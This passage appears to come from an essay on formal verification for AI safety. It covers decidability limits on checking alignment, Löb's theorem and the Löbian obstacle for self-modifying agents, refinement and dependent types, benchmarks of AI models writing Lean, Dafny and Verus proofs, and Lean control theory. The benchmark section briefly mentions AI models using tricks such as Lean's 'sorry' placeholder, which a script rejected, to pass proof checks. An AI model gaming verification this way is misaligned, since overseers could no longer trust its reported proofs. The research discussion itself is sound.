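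For agents, which run a model in a loop, Melo and colleagues suggest a global step counter, like the budget in `runAgent`. Even with a step counter, a judge that examines one output at a time can approve a harmful sequence. For example, if the judge allows any inflow of 1 unit, eleven approved commands overflow an empty tank that holds 10.

They also propose giving the system a utility function R(s) − C(t), where R is the reward for reaching state s and C is a cost that grows with time until it exceeds every possible reward. They say this guarantees halting, but it only makes stopping the better choice for a system that actually maximises this function. Whether a trained network does so is the inner alignment problem, the question their paper set out to answer.

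### What halting does not settle

Melo and colleagues also state that making halting decidable makes other non-trivial properties decidable too, alignment in particular. This is false for programs that accept every natural number. Consider a function that watches some other machine for n steps:

```lean
def watch {σ : Type} (halted : σ → Bool) (step : σ → σ) : σ → Nat → Nat
  | s, 0     => if halted s then 1 else 0
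  | s, n + 1 => if halted s then 1 else watch halted step (step s) n
```

A Lean function can simulate a machine for n steps and return 1 if the machine has halted by then and 0 otherwise. Lean accepts the definition because n decreases by one at each recursive call. For a fixed machine and starting state, the function is total, and it returns 1 for some n exactly when the machine eventually halts. An algorithm that decided, for every total program, whether it ever outputs 1 would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

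Even for a simple program, a single question of this kind can be very hard. A short total program can take a number n, check whether any whole numbers a, b, c and k from 1 to n satisfy a^k + b^k = c^k with k at least 3, and output 1 if they do. The statement that it never outputs 1 is Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove.

If the program accepts only numbers below some limit, the question becomes decidable, because one can run the program on each of them. The networks in the paper have inputs of fixed length, so decidability there depends on the finite input space as well as on halting. An agent whose input is an ever-growing history does not have a finite input space, and neither does a controller that should run for years. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that halting would not make a system aligned, only possible to check. In practice, they want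 the number of cases to be closer to 2^80 than to 2^1,000,000, and they suggest about 2^5 final states so that human specialists could examine each one.

### Judging any program and building one

Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that judges every program it receives. A type checker has an easier task because it only has to check a proof that comes with the program. The programmer who wrote the tank's `add` function, for example, also wrote the proof that the result stays below 10. Melo and colleagues make the same distinction when they stress the word "arbitrary". They argue that developers can start from a finite set of components and operations with proven properties and construct infinitely many systems that have those properties.

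Restricting the programs in a language doesn't always reduce its expressive power. Veldhuizen defines a language as capturing a property if all its programs have the property and every function with the property has some program in the language. The diagonal argument shows that no language captures totality, but the filter gives a language that captures safe output. It runs any program and replaces each unsafe result with a safe one, so a program that was already safe behaves as before. Knowing that the filter will never replace a result, however, requires a proof that the original program was safe. Veldhuizen proves more generally that translating a program into a language that captures a property, by steps that provably preserve the program's behaviour, is at least as hard as proving that the program has the property. If the property is undecidable, no automatic procedure can do the translation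 in every case.

Even a sound proof checker will reject some safe programs. Suppose a total controller tests, on input n, whether n is the code of a Lean proof that the controller never opens the valve. It opens the valve if so and keeps it closed otherwise. If such a proof existed, the controller would open the valve on the input that encodes it, making the proven statement false. So if Lean proves only true statements, the valve stays closed for every input, but Lean cannot prove it. This is an instance of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* uses the theorem to argue that an AI system can be safe without its safety being provable in a given formal system.

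The safety of a particular system may still be provable, especially when its developers designed it with the proof in mind. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) allows that narrow alignment problems may be solvable under restricted conditions, but calls general guarantees across open-ended deployment infeasible. One reason it gives is that a learned system has to generalise from a finite number of training examples to situations they never covered. This difficulty would remain even if every property of programs were decidable.

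### Languages that interpret themselves

In *Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier*, Brown and Palsberg (2016) wrote an interpreter for System F-omega in System F-omega itself, a small typed language in which every program finishes. The diagonal argument had seemed to show that no total language can contain its own interpreter. Their interpreter works because the code of a program carries that program's type, so programs of different types have codes of different types. The function `evil` uses the same number as both a program and that program's input. With typed codes, the corresponding expression is not guaranteed to have a type, so the diagonal argument does not go through.

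The definition of an interpreter therefore matters. *The Normalization Barrier Revisited* (Ding and Zhang, 2024) lists Brown and Palsberg's two conditions on the code that represents a program, which are that the code must be fully evaluated and that different programs must have different codes. Andrej Bauer (2016), in *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T*, realised that almost any total language with numbers and pairs has a self-interpreter under these conditions. A program's code can be a pair containing a number that identifies the program's text and the program's own fully evaluated form. The interpreter then just returns the second half of the pair. Bauer said that he had abused the definition and asked for a better one.

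He also proved a limit for codes that are plain numbers. Suppose the language has a function u, where u(n, m) is the result of running program number n on input m, for programs that take a number and return a value of some type T. Take any function f from T to T and define g(n) = f(u(n, n)). If k is the code of g, then u(k, k) = g(k) = f(u(k, k)), so f leaves the value u(k, k) unchanged. But adding 1 changes every number, and negation changes both true and false. A total language with such codes therefore cannot define an interpreter for its programs that return numbers, or for those that return true or false.

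Ding and Zhang then considered the usual kind of interpreter, which receives a program as text, checks its types and reports an error if the check fails. Their interpreter takes a number that encodes the text and returns either the code of the fully evaluated program or an error value. Since the codes of all programs now have the same type, a program can take its own code as input. Given a function that combines the code of a program with the code of an input, they construct a program whose result contains the code of that same result. This is impossible with an ordinary numbering, because the number of a text is larger than any number written out in it, so no such interpreter for F-omega can be written in F-omega. They leave open whether a similar limit holds for typed codes if the interpreter must return the code of the evaluated program.

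### Löb's theorem

The same limit has a logical version. If types are statements and programs are proofs, an interpreter for programs of type X is a function from codes of proofs of X to proofs of X. Its type is the statement "if X is provable, then X is true", written □X → X, where □X means "X is provable". By Löb's theorem, a formal system able to reason about its own proofs can prove □X → X only if it can already prove X.

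The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. *Löb's Theorem* (2016), which formalises the theorem in Agda, takes "Santa Claus exists" as X. Let S be the sentence "if S is provable, then Santa Claus exists", and suppose the system can prove □X → X.

- Assume that S is provable. The system can then also prove that S is provable, and applying S to this gives a proof that Santa Claus exists. So X is provable, and by □X → X it is true.
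- This derives X from the assumption that S is provable, which is exactly what S states. The system has therefore proved S.
- Since S is provable, X follows.

When X is a contradiction, the theorem implies that a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The first Agda version of the proof takes twelve lines. It defines a tiny language whose only rule is Löb's theorem itself, and then an interpretation of that language in Agda. The main line is

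```
⟦ Löb f ⟧ = ⟦ f ⟧ (Löb f)
```

Here f is the code of a function from codes of proofs of X to proofs of X. Agda interprets f and applies it to the code `Löb f`. The recursion is structural because f is a part of `Löb f`. This shows that the rule is consistent, and that it stays consistent in larger languages that can be interpreted rule by rule in the same way. The paper then adds a true and a false statement to the language and proves in Agda that the language has no proof of the false one and cannot prove this fact about itself. Another corollary, `no-interpreters`, is that the language contains no interpreter that works for all its types.

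Brown and Palsberg's interpreter is not a counterexample. Their construction has codes for programs but no separate codes for types, and its nearest equivalent of Löb's rule would make the system inconsistent. Later proofs in the Agda paper derive the theorem from weaker assumptions, first from a type that refers to its own code and then from a function that turns a code into the code of that code. The paper leaves for future work a proof for Martin-Löf type theory, on which Agda is based, that does not need this last assumption.

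Coquand's Agda development turns the second incompleteness theorem into a program as well, a total function that takes any proof in Basic Recursive Arithmetic of that system's consistency and returns a proof of 0 = 1. Agda checks the code, none of which Coquand wrote himself, in its `--safe` mode with no added assumptions.

### An agent that must trust its successor

Löb's theorem raises a problem for AI systems that design or rewrite their own successors. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, worked on this problem in the 2010s. Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same T. The agent can't predict every action the successor will take, so it needs a general argument that those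 actions will be safe because the successor acts only if T proves that the action is safe, and whatever T proves is true.

The middle step is □X → X for every statement X of the form "this action is safe". By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only for actions it can already prove safe, but the general argument was supposed to cover the others too. The agent can instead approve a successor that uses a weaker system, if T can prove that everything the weaker system proves is true. But that successor can approve only a successor with a still weaker system, and so on. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle in 2013.

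A typed language avoids the obstacle if the successor's program already contains all the proofs it needs. If the program's type guarantees a safe command for every reading, the parent only has to type-check it once and needs no statement about provability. The obstacle returns if the successor has to find new proofs while it runs. Those proofs are data, and to act on them safely the successor needs a function from codes of proofs to the facts they prove. A language can have such a function for a weaker logic. For example, the `if` in `fill` turns the result of a test into a proof of one inequality. But a language can't have such a function for all of its own proofs.

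Bak, in *On the Löbian obstacle*, objects that MIRI considered only systems at least as strong as Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the natural numbers. He proposes agents that all trust one strongly normalising system (one in which every evaluation ends), such as System T or the calculus of constructions. He wants any candidate system to be able to prove its own consistency, though he is unsure whether this is necessary.

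That requirement is the weak point. If every evaluation ends, the language has no program of the empty type and is therefore consistent, but this argument is made outside the language and doesn't give a proof of consistency within it. Moving to a theory weaker than Peano arithmetic doesn't help much either. Basic Recursive Arithmetic doesn't even have "for every" and "there exists" in its formulas, and Coquand's program still turns any proof of its consistency into a contradiction. Bak also mentions Dan Willard's self-verifying systems, which do prove their own consistency, but they cannot prove that multiplying two numbers always gives a result, so they offer very little arithmetic to an agent that has to reason about the physical world.

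In a follow-up draft, Bak, in *Strongly-normalising agents*, defines what an agent knows as a set of proofs that it has accepted. An agent can replace itself with a successor whose set contains everything in its own. Three of the draft's results correspond to goals that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had set:

- An agent never loses a statement that it has accepted. This holds by definition, because the successor's set includes the old one.
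- If an agent knows that another agent has accepted a proof, it can accept that proof too, by creating a successor that includes it.
- It makes no difference whether the agent found a proof itself or received it in a message.

These results describe a reasonable way for agents to cooperate. Type checking is decidable in such a language, so an agent can check every proof it receives without trusting the sender. But the results apply only to individual proofs that the agent already has. The Löbian obstacle concerns proofs that the successor will find later, and accepting proofs one by one doesn't establish the general statement that everything the successor proves will be true.

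The draft's treatment of values is less developed. Each agent has a function that gives programs a numerical score, and a successor's program must score at least as high as the current one under the current agent's function. Bak does not specify how to compute the score. If it depends on what the program will do, Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every candidate, so the successor would have to come with a proof about its behaviour.

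The remaining goal is for an agent to be able to examine its own program and still approve of it. On this goal, the draft has only a note to explain the "Type : Type" problem and introduce a hierarchy of universes, which are types whose members are types. A language with one universe that contains itself is inconsistent, so Agda, Lean and Rocq arrange universes in levels. A language with one more level can generally prove the consistency of the language without it, but not its own. An agent that relied on this would have to give each successor one level fewer than the agent has, which is the same loss of strength that MIRI described.

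## Weaker languages and cheaper proofs

A weaker language can express less, but a machine can settle more of its statements without help. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger gave an algorithm that decides every statement about whole numbers that uses only addition, comparison and logical words such as "and", "not" and "for every". If statements can also multiply one variable by another, no algorithm can decide them all. For example, if an empty tank fills at 2 units a minute for m minutes, Presburger's algorithm can decide whether the level stays at or below 10 whenever m is at most 5, because 2 × m is just m + m. If the rate r is also a variable, the statement contains r × m and the algorithm no longer applies, though the statement may still be easy to prove.

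A fragment of a logic is decidable if an algorithm can determine whether any given statement in it is valid. Verification languages differ in how closely their specifications keep to decidable fragments, and therefore in how much of the proof the programmer has to write. Sorting is a convenient test case. The property to prove is that the output list is sorted and is a permutation of the input, meaning it contains the same items, each the same number of times.

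### Simple types

In an ordinary typed language, a function that sorts numbers has the type `List Nat → List Nat`. Type checking always finishes and needs no proof. But a function that always returns the empty list also has this type, as does one that returns its input unchanged. The type can't express that the output must be sorted or that it must be a permutation of the input.

### Refinement types and solvers

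The compiler turns each use of a refinement type, such as `{v : Nat | v ≤ 10}`, into a question for an SMT solver. Vazou and colleagues give the example of a division function whose type requires a divisor above 0. If a program divides x by y, and the types guarantee only that both are at least 0, LiquidHaskell has to check this:

```
(x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0)  implies  y > 0
```

The solver looks for values that make the left side true and the right side false. Here y = 0 is such a value, so the compiler rejects the program. If the program divides by y + 1 instead, there is no such value and it compiles.

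The tank with an inexact sensor leads to a similar question:

```
(level ≤ reading + 1 and reading + inflow ≤ 9)  implies  level + inflow ≤ 10
```

No counterexample exists, because one would need level + inflow to be at least 11, and adding the two inequalities on the left gives level + inflow ≤ 10. Here the programmer writes only the types, whereas the caller of the Lean function `add` had to pass a proof as an argument.

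Vazou and colleagues explain that refinement logics admit only conditions from decidable theories, whereas any term of Agda or Rocq can appear in a type. Conditions about lists use simple functions such as `len`. The compiler gives the solver only two facts about `len`, not its full definition. The empty list has length 0, and adding an item to a list adds 1 to its length. These facts are enough to check that applying a function to every item of a list preserves its length.

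LiquidHaskell can also express "sorted", with a list type in which every item is at most as large as each later one. Suppose a function inserts x into a sorted list that begins with y, and puts x in front after testing that x ≤ y. The solver then has to check that x ≤ y and y ≤ v imply x ≤ v for any later item v. The type system handles the generalization to every later item, so the solver only has to reason about three numbers.

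Permutation is harder. Solvers can reason about sets, so a type can require the output to have the same set of items and the same length as the input. But for the input [3, 1, 3], the sorted output [1, 1, 3] meets both conditions and isn't a permutation.

### Solvers with "for every"

The full property needs multisets, collections that record how often each item occurs. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, provides them:

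```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

Each `ensures` line is a condition on the result. The first covers all pairs of positions, and the solver can't try every pair. It picks instances by rules of thumb, so it may run out of time or return no answer even when the statement is true. Solvers are also poor at finding proofs by induction, so the programmer has to supply the invariants.

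Selection sort, for example, repeatedly moves the smallest remaining item to the end of a finished part. After k passes its loop has this invariant:

- The first k items are sorted.
- None of them is larger than any later item.
- The whole list has the same multiset as the input.

The solver checks that the invariant holds at the start, that each pass preserves it, and that it implies both `ensures` lines once k reaches the end of the list. If the programmer leaves out the second condition, the check fails because the next item added to the finished part could be smaller than the items already there.

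Verus does the same kind of checking for Rust, a language for systems software. *P³* (2026), a paper on planning a program and its proof together, lists the parts of a Verus proof: conditions on inputs and outputs, loop invariants, termination measures, "ghost" variables that exist only for the proof, and lemmas that help the solver. F* lies between these verifiers and the fully dependently typed languages, since users can write the proofs its solver doesn't find.

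### Full dependent types

In Lean, `(sort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (sort xs).Perm xs` states the whole property. For insertion sort, the main step of the proof is a lemma about placing one number into a list:

```lean
def place (x : Nat) : List Nat → List Nat
  | []      => [x]
  | y :: ys => if x ≤ y then x :: y :: ys else y :: place x ys

theorem place_perm (x : Nat) (ys : List Nat) :
    (place x ys).Perm (x :: ys) := by
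  induction ys with
  | nil => exact .refl _
  | cons y ys ih =>
    simp only [place]
    split
    · exact .refl _
    · exact (ih.cons y).trans (.swap x y ys)
```

The lemma is that `place x ys` is a permutation of x followed by ys. If ys is empty or x ≤ y, where y is the first item of ys, the two lists are identical. Otherwise y stays in front, the induction hypothesis `ih` covers the items behind it, and swapping x and y completes the proof. Proving that the result is sorted takes another induction, which uses this lemma to show that the items behind y are x and those that were already there.

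Wesselink et al. note in *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) that Lean, Rocq and the similar prover Isabelle generally need more explicit proofs than Dafny, although they also have automation. No algorithm can find a proof or a refutation for every statement in such a language. Checking a finished proof is mechanical, with a theoretical exception in Lean. Mario Carneiro showed in 2019 that no algorithm can completely implement Lean's typing rules, so Lean's kernel uses a slightly weaker test.

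| Step | What it can state about sorting | Does checking finish? | Who supplies the proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple types | a list goes in and a list comes out | always | no proof needed |
| Refinement types in a decidable logic (LiquidHaskell, 2014) | sorted, same length, same set of items | yes in principle, but it can be slow | the solver |
| SMT-based verifiers (Dafny, Verus, F*) | the full property | not always | the solver, with invariants and lemmas from the programmer |
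| Full dependent types (Agda, Rocq, Lean) | the full property | yes in practice, for a finished proof | a person or an AI model, with help from tactics |

### How often AI models find the proofs

In vericoding, an AI model receives a formal specification and writes both the program and a machine-checked proof that it meets the specification. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) collects 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean, of which 10,868 passed its quality checks. Many came from older benchmarks, and language models had translated them between verification languages. For most tasks, each of the nine models tested had five attempts and received the checker's error messages after each failure. A script rejected tricks such as `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

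The tasks weren't the same in all three languages. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) removed this difference by having experts in formal methods write equivalent specifications in each language for 77 textbook algorithms, including balanced search trees and maximum flow. After a program passed the verifier, a language model judged whether it used the requested algorithm.

The newest comparison comes from Asymptotic, a company that sells a Lean-based verifier for Rust. The 1,007 programming-contest problems in *VeriContest* (2026) come with Rust code and Verus specifications, which Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) translated into Lean in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*. They report that GPT-5.5, the best model in the original test in May, produced an accepted Verus proof for 13.95% of the problems with a single attempt at each. In October, Claude Opus 5.5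 agents with up to 40 attempts proved all 1,325 resulting Lean theorems, at a median of 3.4 minutes and $1.20 each. Asymptotic also gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten attempts at Verus proofs for the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs.

| Test | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues, solved by at least one of nine models (September 2025) | 82% | 44% | 27% |
| Zhao and colleagues, Gemini-3 Flash (February 2026) | 40% | 25% | 8% |
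| Zhao and colleagues, GPT-5.3 Codex (February 2026) | 43% | 12% | 12% |
| Serbanuta and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5, longest 50 problems (October 2026) | not tested | 49 of 50 | all 47 that were also in the Lean set |

The best single model in 2025 solved 68% of the Dafny tasks, 31% of the Verus tasks and 18% of the Lean tasks.

### What the gap measured

The three languages differ in how much of the proof the solver finds. Expressive power alone doesn't explain the gap, since all three can state that a list is sorted and is a permutation of another, and the models in the study by Zhao and colleagues had equivalent specifications in each. In Dafny, Gemini-3 Flash soon stopped making syntax errors and spent its remaining attempts on the logic. In Verus it kept making syntax and type errors, and in Lean it often cited lemmas that don't exist.

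Some of Verus's difficulty comes from the programs rather than the logic. Dafny's integers can be as large as needed, while Rust's have a fixed size, so a Verus proof has to rule out overflow. In 8-bit arithmetic, 250 + 10 can wrap around to 4, which would pass the tank's test. On 62 tasks about very large numbers that were in all three sets, Bursuc and colleagues found that the models solved 48% in Dafny, 13% in Lean and 5% in Verus.

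Bursuc and colleagues suspect that Lean's low rate comes mostly from models having learned Lean from mathematics rather than from program proofs. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Goedel-Code-Prover*, point out that textbooks and online discussions are full of mathematical arguments, but almost nobody writes in prose about proving a program correct. Each program also defines its own functions, for which no library has lemmas. Li and colleagues trained a small model to break correctness proofs into lemmas and prove each one. It proved 62% of the Lean versions of the 77 algorithms correct, although it was given the finished programs and did not have to write them.

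Results depended heavily on the test setup. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, an MIT thesis, reran 423 of the Lean vericoding tasks. With the original five attempts and no extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 solved 24.6%. Yao then let the model reason before answering, continue one conversation instead of starting afresh after each failure, and search Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library. It solved 60.3% within ten calls to the model and 95.0% within fifty, while the smaller GPT-5.4-mini solved only 57.0% with fifty calls. Yao made all three changes together, so the contribution of the library search is unclear, but the improvement shows that most of the original failures on these tasks weren't due to Lean's expressive power.

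By October 2026, the gap between Verus and Lean on contest problems had almost disappeared, at least for Claude Opus 5.5. This comparison doesn't show which language requires less proof effort. The Lean agents had tools and worked examples, while the Verus runs were plain requests to the model, but the Verus reference proofs had been public since May, so the model may have seen them in training.

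Larger programs are still hard to verify. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) ran many copies of Claude Fable 5 in parallel on Lean proofs. Their system settled, by proof or refutation, all 77 of the textbook algorithms and 597 of 600 proof tasks from industrial code. Earlier systems had proved at most 3% of the industrial tasks. They then wrote new tasks by translating Rust programs into Lean, along with their overflow checks and array bounds. With 30 minutes per statement, the system proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000. The rate was 84% for statements about edge cases but 31% for explicit contracts.

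*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on whole Lean projects. The best agent, built on GPT-5.5, wrote code and proofs that met 87% of the individual specifications, but it met every specification in only 27 of 43 projects. The unmet specifications usually depended on a few shared invariants that the agent never found.

### If proofs become cheap

In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) proposes that a person write the specification, an AI system write the program and the proof, and a checker of about 300 lines of Python confirm the proof. The talk doesn't discuss restricted languages, but the idea weakens one reason for using them. People limited what specifications could express partly so that a solver could find the proofs. If a model can find a Lean proof for about a dollar, a specification can use `Perm` instead of weaker conditions on sets and lengths. Serbanuta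 and colleagues add that anyone can recheck a Lean proof from its file, whereas a Verus result is a solver's answer.

Making proofs easier to produce doesn't make specifications easier to read. For some of their hardest tasks, Zhao and colleagues proved in Lean that removing any clause of the specification would allow unintended behaviour. Without the permutation clause, for example, a sorting program could return any sorted list, including the empty one, and still have a valid proof. They argue that human oversight should move from checking code to checking specifications, which is a substantial job. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of solved tasks by hand, they found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. Specifications can also be nearly as long as the code. Asymptotic's specification for reversing the digits of a number consists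 of a condition and two helper functions, one of them recursive, and a reader has to understand all of it to know what the proof establishes.

Machines can find some of these mistakes. Ye and colleagues let agents submit a proof that no program can meet a specification, or that several specifications contradict each other, and this exposed errors that human reviewers had missed. But Ye and colleagues acknowledge that this method can't show whether a specification means what its author intended. The version of "sorted" that allows [1, 1, 3] as the output for [3, 1, 3] would pass, because programs can meet it.

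A small specification language can make specifications easier or harder for readers to judge. An engineer who has never seen Lean can check `level ≤ 10`. But the small language's substitute for permutation is harder to judge than the real definition, because the reader has to notice that two lists can have the same set of elements and the same length without being permutations of each other.

Even when proofs are cheap, decidable fragments have another advantage, because a decision procedure can show that a statement is false. Ganguly and colleagues' system left 943 statements in their sample unresolved. For each one, the developer doesn't know whether the program is wrong or the proof is just hard to find. A decision procedure would eventually find either a proof or a counterexample, such as y = 0 for the division.

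Developers can get some of this advantage without leaving the richer language. Lean's `omega` tactic handles linear statements about whole numbers, and the kernel checks the proof it produces:

```lean
example (level reading inflow : Nat) (h1 : level ≤ reading + 1)
    (h2 : reading + inflow ≤ 9) : level + inflow ≤ 10 := by omega
```

If someone changes the 9 to a 10, the proof fails, and the error message lists constraints that a possible counterexample would satisfy. One such case is a reading of 5, a true level of 6 and an inflow of 5, which puts 11 units in the tank.

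## Physical models in typed languages

The Lean functions for the water tank represent every quantity as a natural number (`Nat`). This type doesn't distinguish a level from a rate of flow, so `level + rate` compiles, although adding 6 units of water to 2 units per minute makes no sense. A type can rule this out by including the quantity's dimension, such as length, time, mass or a combination like length divided by time for a speed.

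### Dimensions as types

Kennedy's *Relational Parametricity and Units of Measure* (1997) studies a small functional language in which a number's type includes its units. Numbers can be added only if they have the same units, and multiplying numbers also multiplies their units. A squaring function has the type ∀u. num u → num u², meaning that for any units u it turns a number in u into a number in u². Kennedy proved that the choice of units makes no difference to how programs in this language behave. It follows from the type alone that if someone converts the input of such a function from kilograms to pounds, which multiplies it by 2.2, the output must grow by a factor of 2.2², or 4.84.

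Nicola Botta of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and Patrik Jansson of Chalmers put dimensions into a dependently typed language. In their Idris library, which Botta and Jansson (2026), in *Types, equations, dimensions and the Pi theorem*, describe, a dimension is a vector of three integers. They are the exponents of length, time and mass:

| Quantity | Dimension |
|---|---|
| length | [1, 0, 0] |
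| speed | [1, −1, 0] |
| acceleration | [1, −2, 0] |
| force | [1, −2, 1] |
| energy | [2, −2, 1] |

The type `Q d` contains the quantities of dimension d. Multiplying two quantities adds their dimension vectors, and dividing them subtracts the divisor's vector from the dividend's. Addition accepts only two quantities of the same dimension. Each value also records its system of units, so a program can add metres to centimetres and get the right total. The type checker calculates with the vectors, so it confirms automatically that force times length has the dimension of energy.

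For small swings, a pendulum of length l takes 2π√(l/g) to swing back and forth, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. In simplified notation, one can try to write this in two ways:

```
period        : Q Time
period        = 2 * pi * sqrt (l / g)    -- does not compile

periodSquared : Q (Time `Times` Time)
periodSquared = 4 * pi^2 * l / g         -- compiles
```

The textbook formula for a pendulum's period is correct, but Idris rejects it because the library has no square root. The square root of a length would have the dimension length to the power of one half, and the library allows only integer exponents. Botta and Jansson therefore state the law for the squared period. For a pendulum half a metre long it gives 2.01 square seconds, so the period is 1.42 seconds. Rational exponents would allow the textbook formula but make the library more complicated. A square root restricted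 to even exponents would also allow it, since l/g has the dimension [0, 2, 0], or time squared. *A Calculus for Units of Measure with Conversion* (2026) makes the square root a built-in operation, because Kennedy proved that no program can construct a general one from ordinary arithmetic.

Idris also accepts this law:

```
periodSquared = l / g
```

It is false, and for the same pendulum it gives a period of 0.23 seconds. The missing factor 4π² is a pure number with the dimension [0, 0, 0], so leaving it out doesn't change the type. Even the correct formula holds only for small swings. A pendulum that starts at 90 degrees takes about 18% longer than the formula predicts, and the type can't record this because an angle is also a pure number.

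### What the Pi theorem adds

Dimensions can still determine most of a law. The Pi theorem, which Edgar Buckingham stated in 1914, concerns a quantity a that depends on several parameters. Some of them, a₁ to aₖ, have independent dimensions, so that none of these dimensions is a combination of the others. The remaining m parameters have dimensions that are combinations of those. The law must then have the form

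a = a₁^p₁ · … · aₖ^pₖ · Φ(Π₁, …, Πₘ)

where each Π is one of the remaining parameters, made dimensionless by dividing it by powers of a₁ to aₖ. Only the function Φ is unknown. The period of a pendulum could depend on its mass, its length, gravity and the starting angle θ. The theorem gives √(l/g) · Φ(θ), and the mass drops out. Testing ten values of each parameter would take 10,000 experiments, but finding Φ takes ten.

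Botta and Jansson write the theorem as an Idris type. A program of this type would take a law f and three proofs:

- f doesn't depend on the choice of units, so one numerical function computes the output's measurement from the inputs' measurements in every system of units;
- the dimensions of a₁ to aₖ are independent;
- the dimensions of the remaining parameters are combinations of them.

A constructive proof would be a program that returns the exponents, the function Φ and a proof of the equation. The library contains no such program. The usual proof assumes that the dimension of a is independent of the others and derives a contradiction, and in Idris such a proof doesn't provide the exponents.

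The basic version of the library has only two systems of units, SI and centimetre-gram-second, and both measure time in seconds. A "law" that assigns one second to every length therefore gives the same number in both systems and meets the condition on units, although no power of a length is a time. With only these two systems, the Idris version of the theorem is false. Botta and Jansson acknowledge that two systems are too few for the principle. They sketch a version in which any positive length, time and mass can serve as units, but Idris can't confirm that its conversion functions terminate.

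In their practical substitute, `applyPi`, the user supplies the exponents, proofs that the dimensions match, and any numerical function Φ. The result is a law that provably doesn't depend on which of the library's systems of units is used. Φ can come from experiments or machine learning, but the proof doesn't cover its accuracy.

### Sets that a system cannot leave

Dimensions constrain a single formula, but whether a tank overflows depends on how its level changes over time. Suppose that a controller tries to keep the level at 5 and corrects a fifth of the error every minute. If x is the difference between the level and 5, then

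xₖ₊₁ = 0.8 · xₖ

From a level of 9, the successive values of x are 4, 3.2, 2.56 and 2.05. The tank overflows if x exceeds 5.

A set of states is forward-invariant if the system never leaves it after entering it. The interval from −4 to 4 is such a set, and a proof needs to cover only one step:

```lean
example (x : ℝ) (h : -4 ≤ x ∧ x ≤ 4) :
    -4 ≤ 4/5 * x ∧ 4/5 * x ≤ 4 := by
  constructor <;> linarith [h.1, h.2]
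```

The tactic `linarith` proves facts that follow from linear inequalities. Induction then extends the result to every later step, as in the proof about the car in a crosswind. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (Mejari, Piga and Forgione, 2026) proves the general case in Lean: under the rule xₖ₊₁ = a · xₖ, every interval from −r to r is invariant if a lies between −1 and 1. If a is 1.1, a starting value of 4 grows to 4.4, 4.84 and 5.32, and the tank overflows after three minutes.

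A Lyapunov function provides such sets and often also shows that the system approaches its target. It assigns a number V(x) to every state, is zero only at the target, is positive everywhere else and never increases as the system moves. For the tank, V(x) = x² works. Each step multiplies V by 0.64, so its successive values are 16, 10.24, 6.55 and 4.19. Since V can't increase, every set of the form V(x) ≤ c is invariant, and c = 16 gives the interval from −4 to 4 again. The factor of 0.64 also means that x approaches 0 but never reaches it, like the robot that halves its distance to the wall.

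Real water moves continuously, so a more faithful model is a differential equation such as dx/dt = −0.2x, which gives the rate of change of x at each moment. There are no steps for an induction, but calculus gives the rate of change of V as 2x · (−0.2x) = −0.4x². This is never positive, so V never increases. The argument doesn't require solving the equation, which is useful because most nonlinear systems have no solution that can be written as a formula.

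### Control theory in Lean

*Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (Doll and Shames, 2026) presents a library of the general theorems behind these arguments. A target, which can be a single state or a set of states, is stable if the system stays within any chosen distance of it whenever it starts close enough. The main theorem is that a Lyapunov function V guarantees stability if V is continuous and, for some positive bound, the states where V is at most that bound form a compact set. In ordinary space, a set is compact if it is bounded and includes its edges. The theorem doesn't assume continuous motion, so it also covers systems that jump, such as a heater that a thermostat switches on and off. As an example, Doll and Shames prove that the state 0 is stable for dx/dt = −rx if r is at least 0, and that nearby states approach it if r is positive.

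The library also includes the small-gain theorem, which is about two systems that feed into each other. A system's gain is a bound on how much it amplifies a signal. If the product of the two gains is below 1, the loop can't amplify a disturbance without limit. With gains of 0.5 and 1.5, the product is 0.75, so a disturbance that enters the first system grows by a factor of at most 1/(1 − 0.75), or 4.

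Solutions to a differential equation may not exist for all time. Under dx/dt = x², for example, a system that starts at 1 reaches infinity after one unit of time and has no state after that. Mathlib doesn't yet have the theorems that rule this out for well-behaved equations, so Doll and Shames assume that solutions exist for all time. Without that assumption, they can't yet prove a general stability result for equilibria of differential equations.

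The number 0.8 in the tank's rule has to come from measurements, and estimating such numbers is part of system identification. If x goes from 4 to 3.2, then a is 0.8. If x starts at 0, it stays at 0 for every a, so the measurements can't determine a. Mejari and colleagues prove in Lean that one noise-free step determines a exactly when the starting value isn't 0. The theorem has to state this condition because Lean defines division by zero to give 0, so the estimate 0/0 would be 0 whatever the true a was.

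Mejari and colleagues also formalised a lemma for recovering the random noise in a system from measured disturbances, taken from a standard textbook by Lennart Ljung. The textbook proof exchanges the order of two infinite sums, a step that had to be justified in Lean. They found that the step is always valid if the noise is bounded. Under the textbook's weaker assumption, the lemma holds with probability 1 but not in every run, and they give a counterexample, though an engineer may never encounter such a case.

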